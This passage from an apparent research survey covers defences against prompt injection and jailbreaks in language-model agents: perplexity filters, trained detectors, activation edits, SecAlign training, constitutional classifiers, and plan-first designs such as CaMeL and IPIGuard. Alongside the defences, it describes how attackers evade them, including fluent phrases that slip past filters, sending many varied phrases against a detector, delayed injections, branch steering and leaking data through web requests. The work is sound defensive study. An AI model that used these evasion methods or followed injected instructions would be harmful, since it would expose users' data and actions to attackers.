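p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, while strings produced by gradient-guided search often have very high perplexity.

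Averaging can hide a short phrase in a long document. Suppose an email of 2,000 tokens has a perplexity of about 20, and an attacker adds 20 tokens with a perplexity of about 22,000. The perplexity of the whole email rises only to about 21.5. A filter can avoid this by scoring short stretches of text separately, but then a part number or a line of code may look as suspicious as an attack.

Readable phrases are a more serious problem for these filters. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, list several search methods whose fluent output can get past them. Readable phrases can also be more effective. Hofer and colleagues had a language model write universal phrases, and the best of these succeeded more often than GCG strings on Qwen3-4B. A perplexity filter would therefore tend to stop only the weaker attacks.

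### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a classifier, often a small language model, that learns from labelled examples to tell clean documents from ones that contain injections. It can detect wording that was not in its examples, unlike a blocklist, and fluent attacks, unlike a perplexity filter. The detector scores each document, and the software blocks any document that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more clean documents.

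Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden, because attacks are rare. If 100 documents in a million contain injections, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often set the same limit, called a false-positive budget, on the share of clean documents each may flag.

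Detectors can fail on an unfamiliar form of attack. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied injections that have no effect when the agent first reads them and act only later in the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, three publicly released detectors caught at most 52.7% of these injections. The researchers then retrained existing detectors on examples of them. Attacks on an agent with working tools succeeded 34.3% of the time without a detector and 7.5% to 8.1% of the time with the retrained detectors. The main weakness of the released detectors was therefore probably a lack of suitable training data.

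The researchers' own detector lowered the rate to 3.0%, but its permitted false-positive rate was 5%, so it could block one clean document in 20. The same program generated the attacks for both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from recognising that program's sentence patterns. Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the detector could do better.

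Another approach, known-answer detection, gives a second language model a simple task together with the document. If the model fails at the task, it has probably followed an instruction in the document instead. Earlier work had reported near-perfect accuracy, but Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, reduced the detection rate to as little as 1.5% with attacks designed to evade it.

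### One hundred phrases against a 99% detector

Even a very accurate detector leaves an attacker with many phrases a good chance of getting one through. Suppose it catches each phrase with a probability of 99%, and the attacker sends 100 different phrases. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

In practice the outcomes are correlated, because a detector that misses one version of a pattern often misses the others. The table compares independent phrases with two cases in which the detector catches either all versions of a pattern or none.

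| Phrases sent | Chance that at least one gets through | Average number getting through when any does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent phrases | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10 patterns, 10 variations of each | 9.6% | 10.5 |
| 100 variations of one pattern | 1% | 100 |

In every row of the table, the expected number of phrases that get through is one. Correlation makes failures rarer, but each failure lets more phrases through. An attacker who needs only one success should therefore vary the pattern as much as possible, which a strategy library makes easier. The table also assumes that the attacker can't find out which patterns the detector misses. An attacker who can will send only those, and the 99% figure is then a poor measure of the risk.

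A phrase that gets past the detector still has to work on the model. If the model follows 5% of the phrases that reach it, and its failures are independent of the detector's, the chance that at least one of the 100 independent phrases succeeds is about 5%. This is a good reason to combine detection with training the model to resist. The benefit shrinks if an attacker tunes a phrase against the detector and the model together, because their failures are then no longer independent.

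### What defenders can learn from a few attacks

A few samples can help a defender as much as an attacker. In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested how quickly a defender could respond to new jailbreaks after seeing as few as one successful example of each of six attack strategies. They protected GPT-4o and two small open models with a guard, a separate model that checks each request before the main model answers it. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example on other harmful subjects, and the researchers retrained the guard on these imitations and harmless requests.

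With one example of each strategy, the retrained guard reduced the success of new attacks more than 240-fold when they used the same strategies and more than 15-fold when they used altered versions. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Pattern-matching rules that a language model wrote from the same examples worked well on the original strategies but generalised worse to the altered ones. A retrained detector is therefore a better response to a new phrase than a list of patterns, although the list may be quicker to install.

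Much of the protection came from the imitations. Attack success, averaged over original and altered strategies, was about 12% when the guard had only the observed examples and about 1.3% when it also had the full set of imitations. "One example" therefore understates how much data the defence used, just as AutoInject's five source tasks understate how much searching it took to find its strings.

This approach depends on someone noticing that an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues point out that it suits cases where each failure does little harm, because the defender needs time to respond. They also warn that attackers who know how the guard learns could design attacks to exploit it. Their tests don't measure that risk because the altered strategies were chosen in advance.

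Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, used few samples in a different way, editing the internal state of a model while it runs and leaving its weights unchanged. They collected records of agents under attack in AgentDojo and subtracted the average activations in the runs that resisted from the average in the runs that were hijacked. This gives a direction d that points towards hijacking, much like the refusal direction in the jailbreak studies. During a new run, they changed the activations h by the rule

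$$h\leftarrow h-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\langle h,d\rangle-\mu\big)\,d$$

Here μ is the average position of harmless prompts along the direction, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The rule edits the activations only when they lie further towards hijacking than μ.

On Qwen-2.5-7B in the Slack tasks, a direction based on 240 records lowered attack success by 13.4 percentage points, from 34.6% to 21.2%. A direction based on only 32 records lowered it by 9.8 points. Directions also kept 70% to 75% of their effect on types of attack absent from the training records. The completion rate for the user's own tasks changed by less than two points.

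The edit still left about one attack in five successful, and it did not transfer well. A direction learned from one set of simulated tool outputs cut the attack success rate in that setting from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on attacks in Slack or in an agent's stored memory. Adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it.

Detecting the problem inside a model may not provide a way to fix it. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to tell whether a command was an instruction from the user or part of the data. Given one command of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly about 92% of the time, even when the formatting was misleading. But editing the activations along the direction that separated instructions from data barely changed how often attacks in Slack succeeded. Only editing along the direction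 based on actual hijackings had a substantial effect.

### Training on obedient and hijacked answers

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore instructions in outside material. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, did this with preference optimisation, the method of training on better and worse replies that made some models more resistant to jailbreaks. (The first author is not the Chen of *Learning to Inject*.)

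Each training example starts with a user's instruction and some data, into which the researchers insert an unrelated instruction. Suppose the user wants a product description translated, and the description also contains a question about the height of a mountain. The obedient answer is the translation, and the hijacked answer gives the height. Software can generate such pairs in bulk, since it knows which instruction came from the user and nobody has to judge the answers. Training minimises the loss

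$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(\text{obedient})-g(\text{hijacked})\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

In this formula, x is the input with the injection, and g(y) measures how much more likely the answer y has become since training began. p_new is the probability that the model in training gives y, and p_old is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. When training starts, g is 0 for both answers and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the obedient answer becomes more likely relative to the hijacked one.

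StruQ, an earlier defence, trained models only on correct answers, and attacks tuned with an automatic search still beat it more than half the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model also has to learn what a wrong answer looks like, because making one answer more likely does not rule out the many others it could give. They tested their defence, SecAlign, on five models. Hand-written attacks never succeeded, and tuned attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. The tuned attacks included a universal trigger found with the method of Pasquini and colleagues.

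SecAlign can make a model much worse at agent tasks, although it had earlier seemed to do no harm to ordinary use. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The attack success rate was 0%, but this could partly reflect the model's failure to complete most tasks of any kind.

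The researchers traced the failure partly to where the injections appeared in training. SecAlign always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction in its input. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model gave empty replies to some requests. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also uses the original model's answers as training targets, whereas SecAlign used answers from an old OpenAI model.

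| Position of injections | Source of training answers | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| End (SecAlign) | Old OpenAI model | 6.2% | 0% |
| End | Original model | 15.5% | 0% |
| Beginning or end | Old OpenAI model | 15.5% | 0% |
| Beginning or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Beginning or end (Meta-SecAlign) | Original model | 84.5% | 1.9% |

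The varied positions and the new answers only worked together, since either change alone left the model completing 15.5% of tasks. Chen and colleagues credit the varied positions with a 69-point gain in completed tasks, but the same reasoning would credit the new answers with 69 points too. The GPT-5 answers, which were of high quality but in a different style from the model's own, gave worse results on both measures.

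The final 84.5% is unexpectedly higher than the undefended model's 59.8%. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes failed to produce a usable tool call or kept repeating one, and the training seems to have fixed both faults, though the researchers could not explain why. On three other models, the share of completed tasks fell by one to about two percentage points, which is probably a better estimate of how much the defence reduces performance. The defence needs no extra computation after training.

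The defence remains seriously vulnerable to tuned attacks. GCG attacks tuned directly on the defended 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% without the defence and 53.8% with SecAlign. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the rate was 20.7%. These attacks required white-box access, but AutoInject, which doesn't need it, succeeded on 21.88% of a set of difficult AgentDojo pairs.

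### Classifiers against universal jailbreaks

Anthropic has published the most work on stopping universal jailbreaks, using classifiers that monitor a conversation from outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject area. This definition is broader than a universal phrase, because the wording may change from question to question. The paper focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where an attacker without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions.

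The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates example requests and answers for each category, and software makes more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The developer can cover a new danger by rewriting the list and generating new examples.

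Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it.

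The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. A later version refused more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype. The later version, which had these modest increases, had faced only automated tests.

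A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had found ways around classifiers of this kind. Some of these attacks relied on answers that looked harmless without the question. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

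| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The exchange classifier's lead over the older system could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two-stage result also suggests an improvement, although the researchers had changed the questions and the rewards by then.

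The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, and the two-stage design reduces this. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. If the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one, the average exchange takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute of running the large one every time. With other improvements, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

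The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the main model has already computed. It uses one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs. Based on the figures in both papers, it would add about 1% to the main model's compute, but this estimate is rough because the researchers protected different models. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

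Cunningham and colleagues report that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Anthropic was testing its own product, so the result deserves some caution. The two-stage system without probes had also survived the reward programme, but experts outside the programme later used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for it, so how long a defence has lasted means little without knowing how skilled the attackers were.

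These classifiers offer little protection against indirect injection. They look for dangerous knowledge, and an instruction to forward an email contains none.

### Training without attack examples

*AnchorRep* describes a jailbreak defence that uses no attacks in training. It builds on the observation that attacks tend to transfer between models of the same family whose internal representations are similar. It measures similarity by comparing how each of two models arranges the same prompts relative to one another, giving a score of 1 if the arrangements match and 0 if they are unrelated. Training lowers this score for harmful prompts, so that the defended model represents them differently from another model. Other parts of the training objective preserve the defended model's normal behaviour.

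The method needs only 30 harmful prompts, and different sets of 30 worked equally well. It also uses 700 harmless or borderline prompts to keep the model useful. Training takes 15 to 30 minutes on one processor. After training, attacks transferred from other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on each of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Mistral-7B had the largest drop, from 36%.

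The side effects differ between models. Unnecessary refusals fell by 7.7 points on Llama-3 but rose by 6.2 on a Qwen model and, on a second benchmark, by 12.8 on Vicuna. The training strength has to suit each model. On Mistral-7B, training at about a quarter of the chosen strength raised unnecessary refusals by 76 points.

*AnchorRep* also reports attacks tuned on the defended models. Their success rate fell in 21 of 25 attack-model combinations and rose in none. On Llama-3, TAP still succeeded 42% of the time, down from 50% before the training. Attacks that directly alter the model's numerical input succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models, though an attacker who can only supply text could not use them. The training targets harmful requests, so there is no reason to expect it to stop an injection with an innocent-looking command.

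### Tests with new tasks and adaptive attackers

A defence can do well in the tests its developers chose and fail elsewhere. To check for this, *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on a common platform built for the purpose. Four try to keep the model on the user's task, and four are detectors. The tasks included answering questions, summarising, completing code and finding passages in long documents. Defences that worked well on some tasks often failed on others.

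They also tested the defences against an attacker model that rewrote its injections after seeing how each defence responded, and it got past many of them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about defences against both jailbreaks and injections. An attacker normally sees a defence before choosing an attack, so researchers should let their test attacks adapt too. Liu and colleagues had already found that phrases retuned against simple defences recovered much of their success. No one has yet run the same test on the attention-based defence of Ben-Tov and colleagues.

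The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks also matters for commercial models. Chen and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI and two from Google, with the developers' built-in defences active, using fixed attacks not tuned to the models. The table shows results for the newer model from each company. SEP, one of the benchmarks, inserts harmless instructions unrelated to the user's task.

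| Model | Attack success on SEP | On InjecAgent | On AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Both commercial models in the table resisted attacks on agents well but often followed the harmless instructions in SEP. Their developers may have focused on preventing harmful actions, or the models may treat a harmless extra question as not worth refusing. Either way, a low attack success rate on one benchmark doesn't show that a model reliably separates instructions from data.

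GPT-5's 0.2% attack success rate on AgentDojo is also far below the 4.7% that Hofer and colleagues measured for their best universal phrases, although the two tests used different selections of cases. Hofer and colleagues had tuned their phrases with feedback from GPT-5. Adaptive attacks also work on newer models. Yin, Jin and colleagues reached a 10.4% success rate against GPT-5.6-Terra.

Commercial agents can be more vulnerable than these rates suggest. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested their delayed injections on nine of them, including OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, with 30 trials on each. The injections succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the agent, while plain commands succeeded in at most 3%. With so few trials, a measured rate of 43% is compatible with a true rate between about 27% and 61%, so the results are too imprecise to rank the agents reliably.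 They do show that resistance to familiar attacks doesn't reliably predict resistance to new ones.

All these defences may fail when the attacker's aim resembles the user's task, as Geng and colleagues found many defences do. If a user asks which of two products is safer, an attacker can add a false statement about safety to a page that the model reads. The page contains no instruction for a detector to find, and a model trained to treat outside text only as information will still use the false statement in its answer.

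## Limiting what an injected phrase can make an agent do

Filters and resistance training only work if a model judges outside text correctly, and attackers tune phrases to make it judge wrongly. Another approach is to assume that some phrases will fool the model and to limit the damage they can do. Developers build the agent so that text from an email or web page can supply information but can't determine which actions the agent takes.

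### A plan made before the agent reads anything

The main example is CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that his design used two language models. A privileged model can use tools and receives only the user's request, while a quarantined model without tools reads emails, files and web pages. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by a label but never receives the text itself.

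In one example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
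2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter gives them to the quarantined model with a narrow question and a required format, such as an email address. It stores the answer as a variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values came from and who may read them. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

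Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the notes to forward the user's whole inbox. Even if the quarantined model is completely fooled, it can only return a document name or an address. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, so the instruction fails whatever its wording.

The attacker can still change the data. If the injected text makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, the program will send the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's design, and the checks in step 4 are meant to fix it.

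### Rules about where data may go

The checks rely on labels that follow each piece of data through the program. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a simple version in which each value has a trust label and a set of permitted readers. If the system derives a value z from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

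$$\text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read the notes, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read a budget, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

Kolluri and colleagues find that two rules are enough for most practical cases. An action may go ahead if the decision to take it and its important arguments come from trusted sources. A message may also go out if every recipient already has permission to read its contents.

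In the example, both Bob's address and the attacker's come from the notes, so neither is trusted. If Bob already has permission to read the document, the second rule lets the system send it to him but not to the attacker. If he doesn't, the system has to ask the user, even though the request is legitimate.

The table shows what different injections in the notes could achieve.

| Attacker's aim | Two separate models alone | With rules on data as well |
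|---|---|---|
| Forward the inbox or make a payment | Fails, because the plan has no such step | Fails |
| Replace Bob's address | Succeeds | Fails unless the user approves it |
| Replace the document with a salary file | Succeeds, and Bob receives the wrong file | Fails unless Bob may read that file or the user approves it |
| Stop the task by returning a useless answer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Mislead a user who asks for a summary | Succeeds | Succeeds |

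*SoK* notes that CaMeL's protection assumes a trusted request and correctly written rules. If the user pastes text from a web page into the request, the privileged model will read any injection in that text.

### Why this matters most against reusable phrases

Blocklists and trained detectors work best on phrases that resemble known ones. CaMeL's planner never reads the injected phrase, so its protection doesn't depend on whether the phrase is already known or how many samples the attacker used to tune it.

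An injected phrase can't make the agent take an action outside its plan. If the plan contains no payment, an attacker can't cause one by sending many different phrases or by planting one phrase in more places. Against a detector, even a very accurate one, sending many different phrases can succeed.

An attacker could still reuse a phrase to change data. For example, they might tune one to make the quarantined model return the same address whenever a program requests an address. The rules on data would then be the only protection.

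### CaMeL and IPIGuard on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo while providing strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. This claim is about security, and the agent still fails at many of the users' tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it completes 67% of them. The figure warrants some caution because they take it from the CaMeL paper, but the entry in their reference list is for a different paper.

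Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it counts a task as failed if the protected agent would need a person's approval, while the unprotected agent may take any action without asking. Many commercial agents ask for approval before taking sensitive actions.

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also plans before reading outside data, but it allows more changes to the plan. A model first draws up a graph of the tool calls a task needs, with links showing which calls depend on the results of others. The agent follows the graph and fills in missing details, such as a recipient's address, as it learns them. It may add steps that only read information, but not steps that change anything.

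Unlike CaMeL, IPIGuard lets the model that fills in the details read untrusted text, so an injection could, for example, change the recipient of a payment the user requested. To prevent this, IPIGuard prompts the model to write a separate tool call for any instruction it finds in the data. The software doesn't run this call but reports it to the model as completed, so the model treats the instruction as done and returns to the user's task.

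An and colleagues tested each part on GPT-4o-mini with AgentDojo's "important instructions" attack, a hand-written template.

| Version | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.0% | 49.9% | 27.2% |
| Fixed plan only | 52.6% | 42.1% | 3.2% |
| Plan and extra reading steps | 65.0% | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| Plan and simulated calls | 51.6% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
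| All parts | 69.1% | 57.1% | 0.6% |

The fixed plan provided most of the security but made the agent much less useful. The extra reading steps restored most of the lost usefulness. With all parts in place, successful attacks fell from about 171 to 4 out of 629. The paper also reports a 67.0% completion rate for the full system without an attack, but the difference is only two of the 97 tasks.

These results don't show that IPIGuard is as secure as CaMeL. All four attacks in the study were fixed templates, and an attacker might tune a phrase that defeats the simulated calls. Even that phrase couldn't add a payment to a task that didn't involve one. The two systems' completion rates also aren't directly comparable, because they may come from different models.

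Extra reading steps can also be risky, because a web request can carry private information in the address. Kolluri and colleagues treat opening an address as a sensitive action in their browser tests. An and colleagues, however, argue that some of the remaining "successes", such as visiting a website the attacker chose, do no real harm.

### Work that can't be planned in advance

The main objection to both systems, raised in *Learning to Inject*, is that fixed plans give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. For example, if a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that arrived by email, no model can plan the steps without reading the list. An and colleagues reply that users should avoid such requests, because an injected instruction would look like part of the job. This is sensible security advice, but it rules out work that people may want an agent to do.

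Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the objection in *Environment Steering*. They tested nine existing defences on AgentDyn, whose tasks are harder to plan than AgentDojo's. In one shopping task, the agent needs a verification code from an email and comes across another email telling it to buy a different product. With CaMeL and some of the other defences, few attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed few tasks.

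Their own system lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each action before it runs. It can distinguish a product in the user's order history from one in an advertisement, even if the two purchase commands look alike. On Qwen3-235B, it completed 61% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. When it blocks an action, it explains which rule the action broke and lets the agent try again. Ending the task at the first violation lowered completion by 36.2%, while specific feedback raised it by 6.5% compared with no defence.

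The result depends on rules written for each task. A language model wrote most of them from examples that the researchers had corrected, and a company would have to do similar work for its own tasks. Some AgentDyn documents contain both an injection and information the agent needs. For these, the system uses a language model to look for instructions in the text, so this part of the protection depends on how the injection is worded.

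Other designs keep planning separate but make it more flexible:

- FIDES, an earlier system by some of the same researchers as Kolluri's paper, plans one step at a time. The planner may choose to read untrusted text, but after that it can't take sensitive actions without approval.
- *Kaer* (2026) lets a system revise its plan after a failure. Reports from untrusted agents can only name a type of failure from a list fixed in advance, so they can't contain new instructions.
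- Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check CaMeL's whole program before it runs. If it breaks a rule, such as by omitting a required approval, the planner receives an example of the problem and can correct the program.
- *SPA* (2026) plans with general descriptions of tools and matches them to real tools afterwards. This can fail if no installed tool fits the description.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially hard to plan for, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, which the planner has no access to. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that earlier systems handled only simple settings and a small set of well-defined actions.

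Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write alternatives in advance for events such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

An attacker can't add a step to these plans but can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can lead the agent to click through to a malicious website. CaMeL's rules do little to prevent this because a click has no fixed meaning. Checking the screen against the page's code or asking a second model can help, but an attacker can fool both checks.

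The objection matters less for agents with narrow jobs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises a paper that recommends designs that prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks. Kolluri and colleagues tested their own system, Prudentia, on agents that post comments or upvote posts on simulated websites. Injections hijacked ordinary agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never hijacked Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as ordinary agents and needed no approvals, because neither job requires the agent to act on what other users have written.

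### Narrow permissions

Removing tools that a task doesn't need is a simpler measure. An assistant that summarises supplier brochures, for instance, doesn't need to send money. In the tests by An and colleagues, a defence of this kind called Tool Filter reduced the success rate of the "important instructions" attack from 27.2% to 4.9%. It also used about a quarter fewer input tokens than the unprotected agent, while IPIGuard used more than twice as many.

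Narrow permissions don't help when the user and the attacker need the same tool. With Tool Filter, the attack succeeded in 11.1% of banking cases but only 0.7% of travel cases, probably because banking tasks often require a payment tool that an attacker can also use.

### Asking before sensitive actions

An agent can also ask the user before it pays someone, sends a message or deletes a file. *Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which disrupted the AgentDojo tests because the benchmark is designed for agents that act at once. The paper suggests that training models to seek confirmation may be an effective defence, but it didn't measure how many attacks the questions would have stopped. If the model decides when to ask, an attacker might also tune a phrase that persuades it not to. Software that requires approval for every sensitive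 action doesn't have this weakness.

Users who get frequent confirmation requests may start approving them without reading. Willison mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. As an invented example, suppose a phrase makes an agent request a harmful action 10% of the time and users approve one such request in five. The attack then succeeds about 20 times in 1,000 exposures. If users approve every request, it succeeds about 100 times, as it would without confirmation. Confirmation gives less protection against a widely planted phrase than a plan that leaves the action out, because the attacker only needs a few careless users.

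Labels on data can reduce approval requests by limiting them to actions that break a rule. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed when there were no attacks.

| Agent | Total approvals | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every sensitive action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Uses labels on data | 32.4 | 35.5% |
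| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia does best because its planner has access to the rules and looks for plans that don't break them. It can also prompt the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. With a to-do list of ten items, the user approves the list once and the agent can carry out all ten. But one careless approval makes everything in the list trusted, including any injection the user overlooked. The study assumed that people would review requests and stop harmful ones, so it doesn't show how well approvals work with tired users.

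Tallam and Miller propose matching the checks on an agent's actions to the risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or external actions would need stronger approval. This would save users' attention for the decisions that matter most.

### Leaks and false information

Rules that check each action separately can miss harm caused by a combination of actions. One rule might let an agent copy a report into a shared folder, and another might let it share that folder with a supplier, who could then read the report. Information can also leak through a program's behavior. Tallam and Miller describe a program that makes one web request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who can see the access log can count the requests to learn the number.

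None of these designs ensures that the agent's answers are true. An and colleagues exclude attacks that only change the agent's text, because these usually don't lead to an action. But a person may act on the answer. If a brochure contains false bank details and the agent repeats them in a summary, the user may send the payment themselves. The interface could show that the details came from an outside document, but the user would still have to check them.
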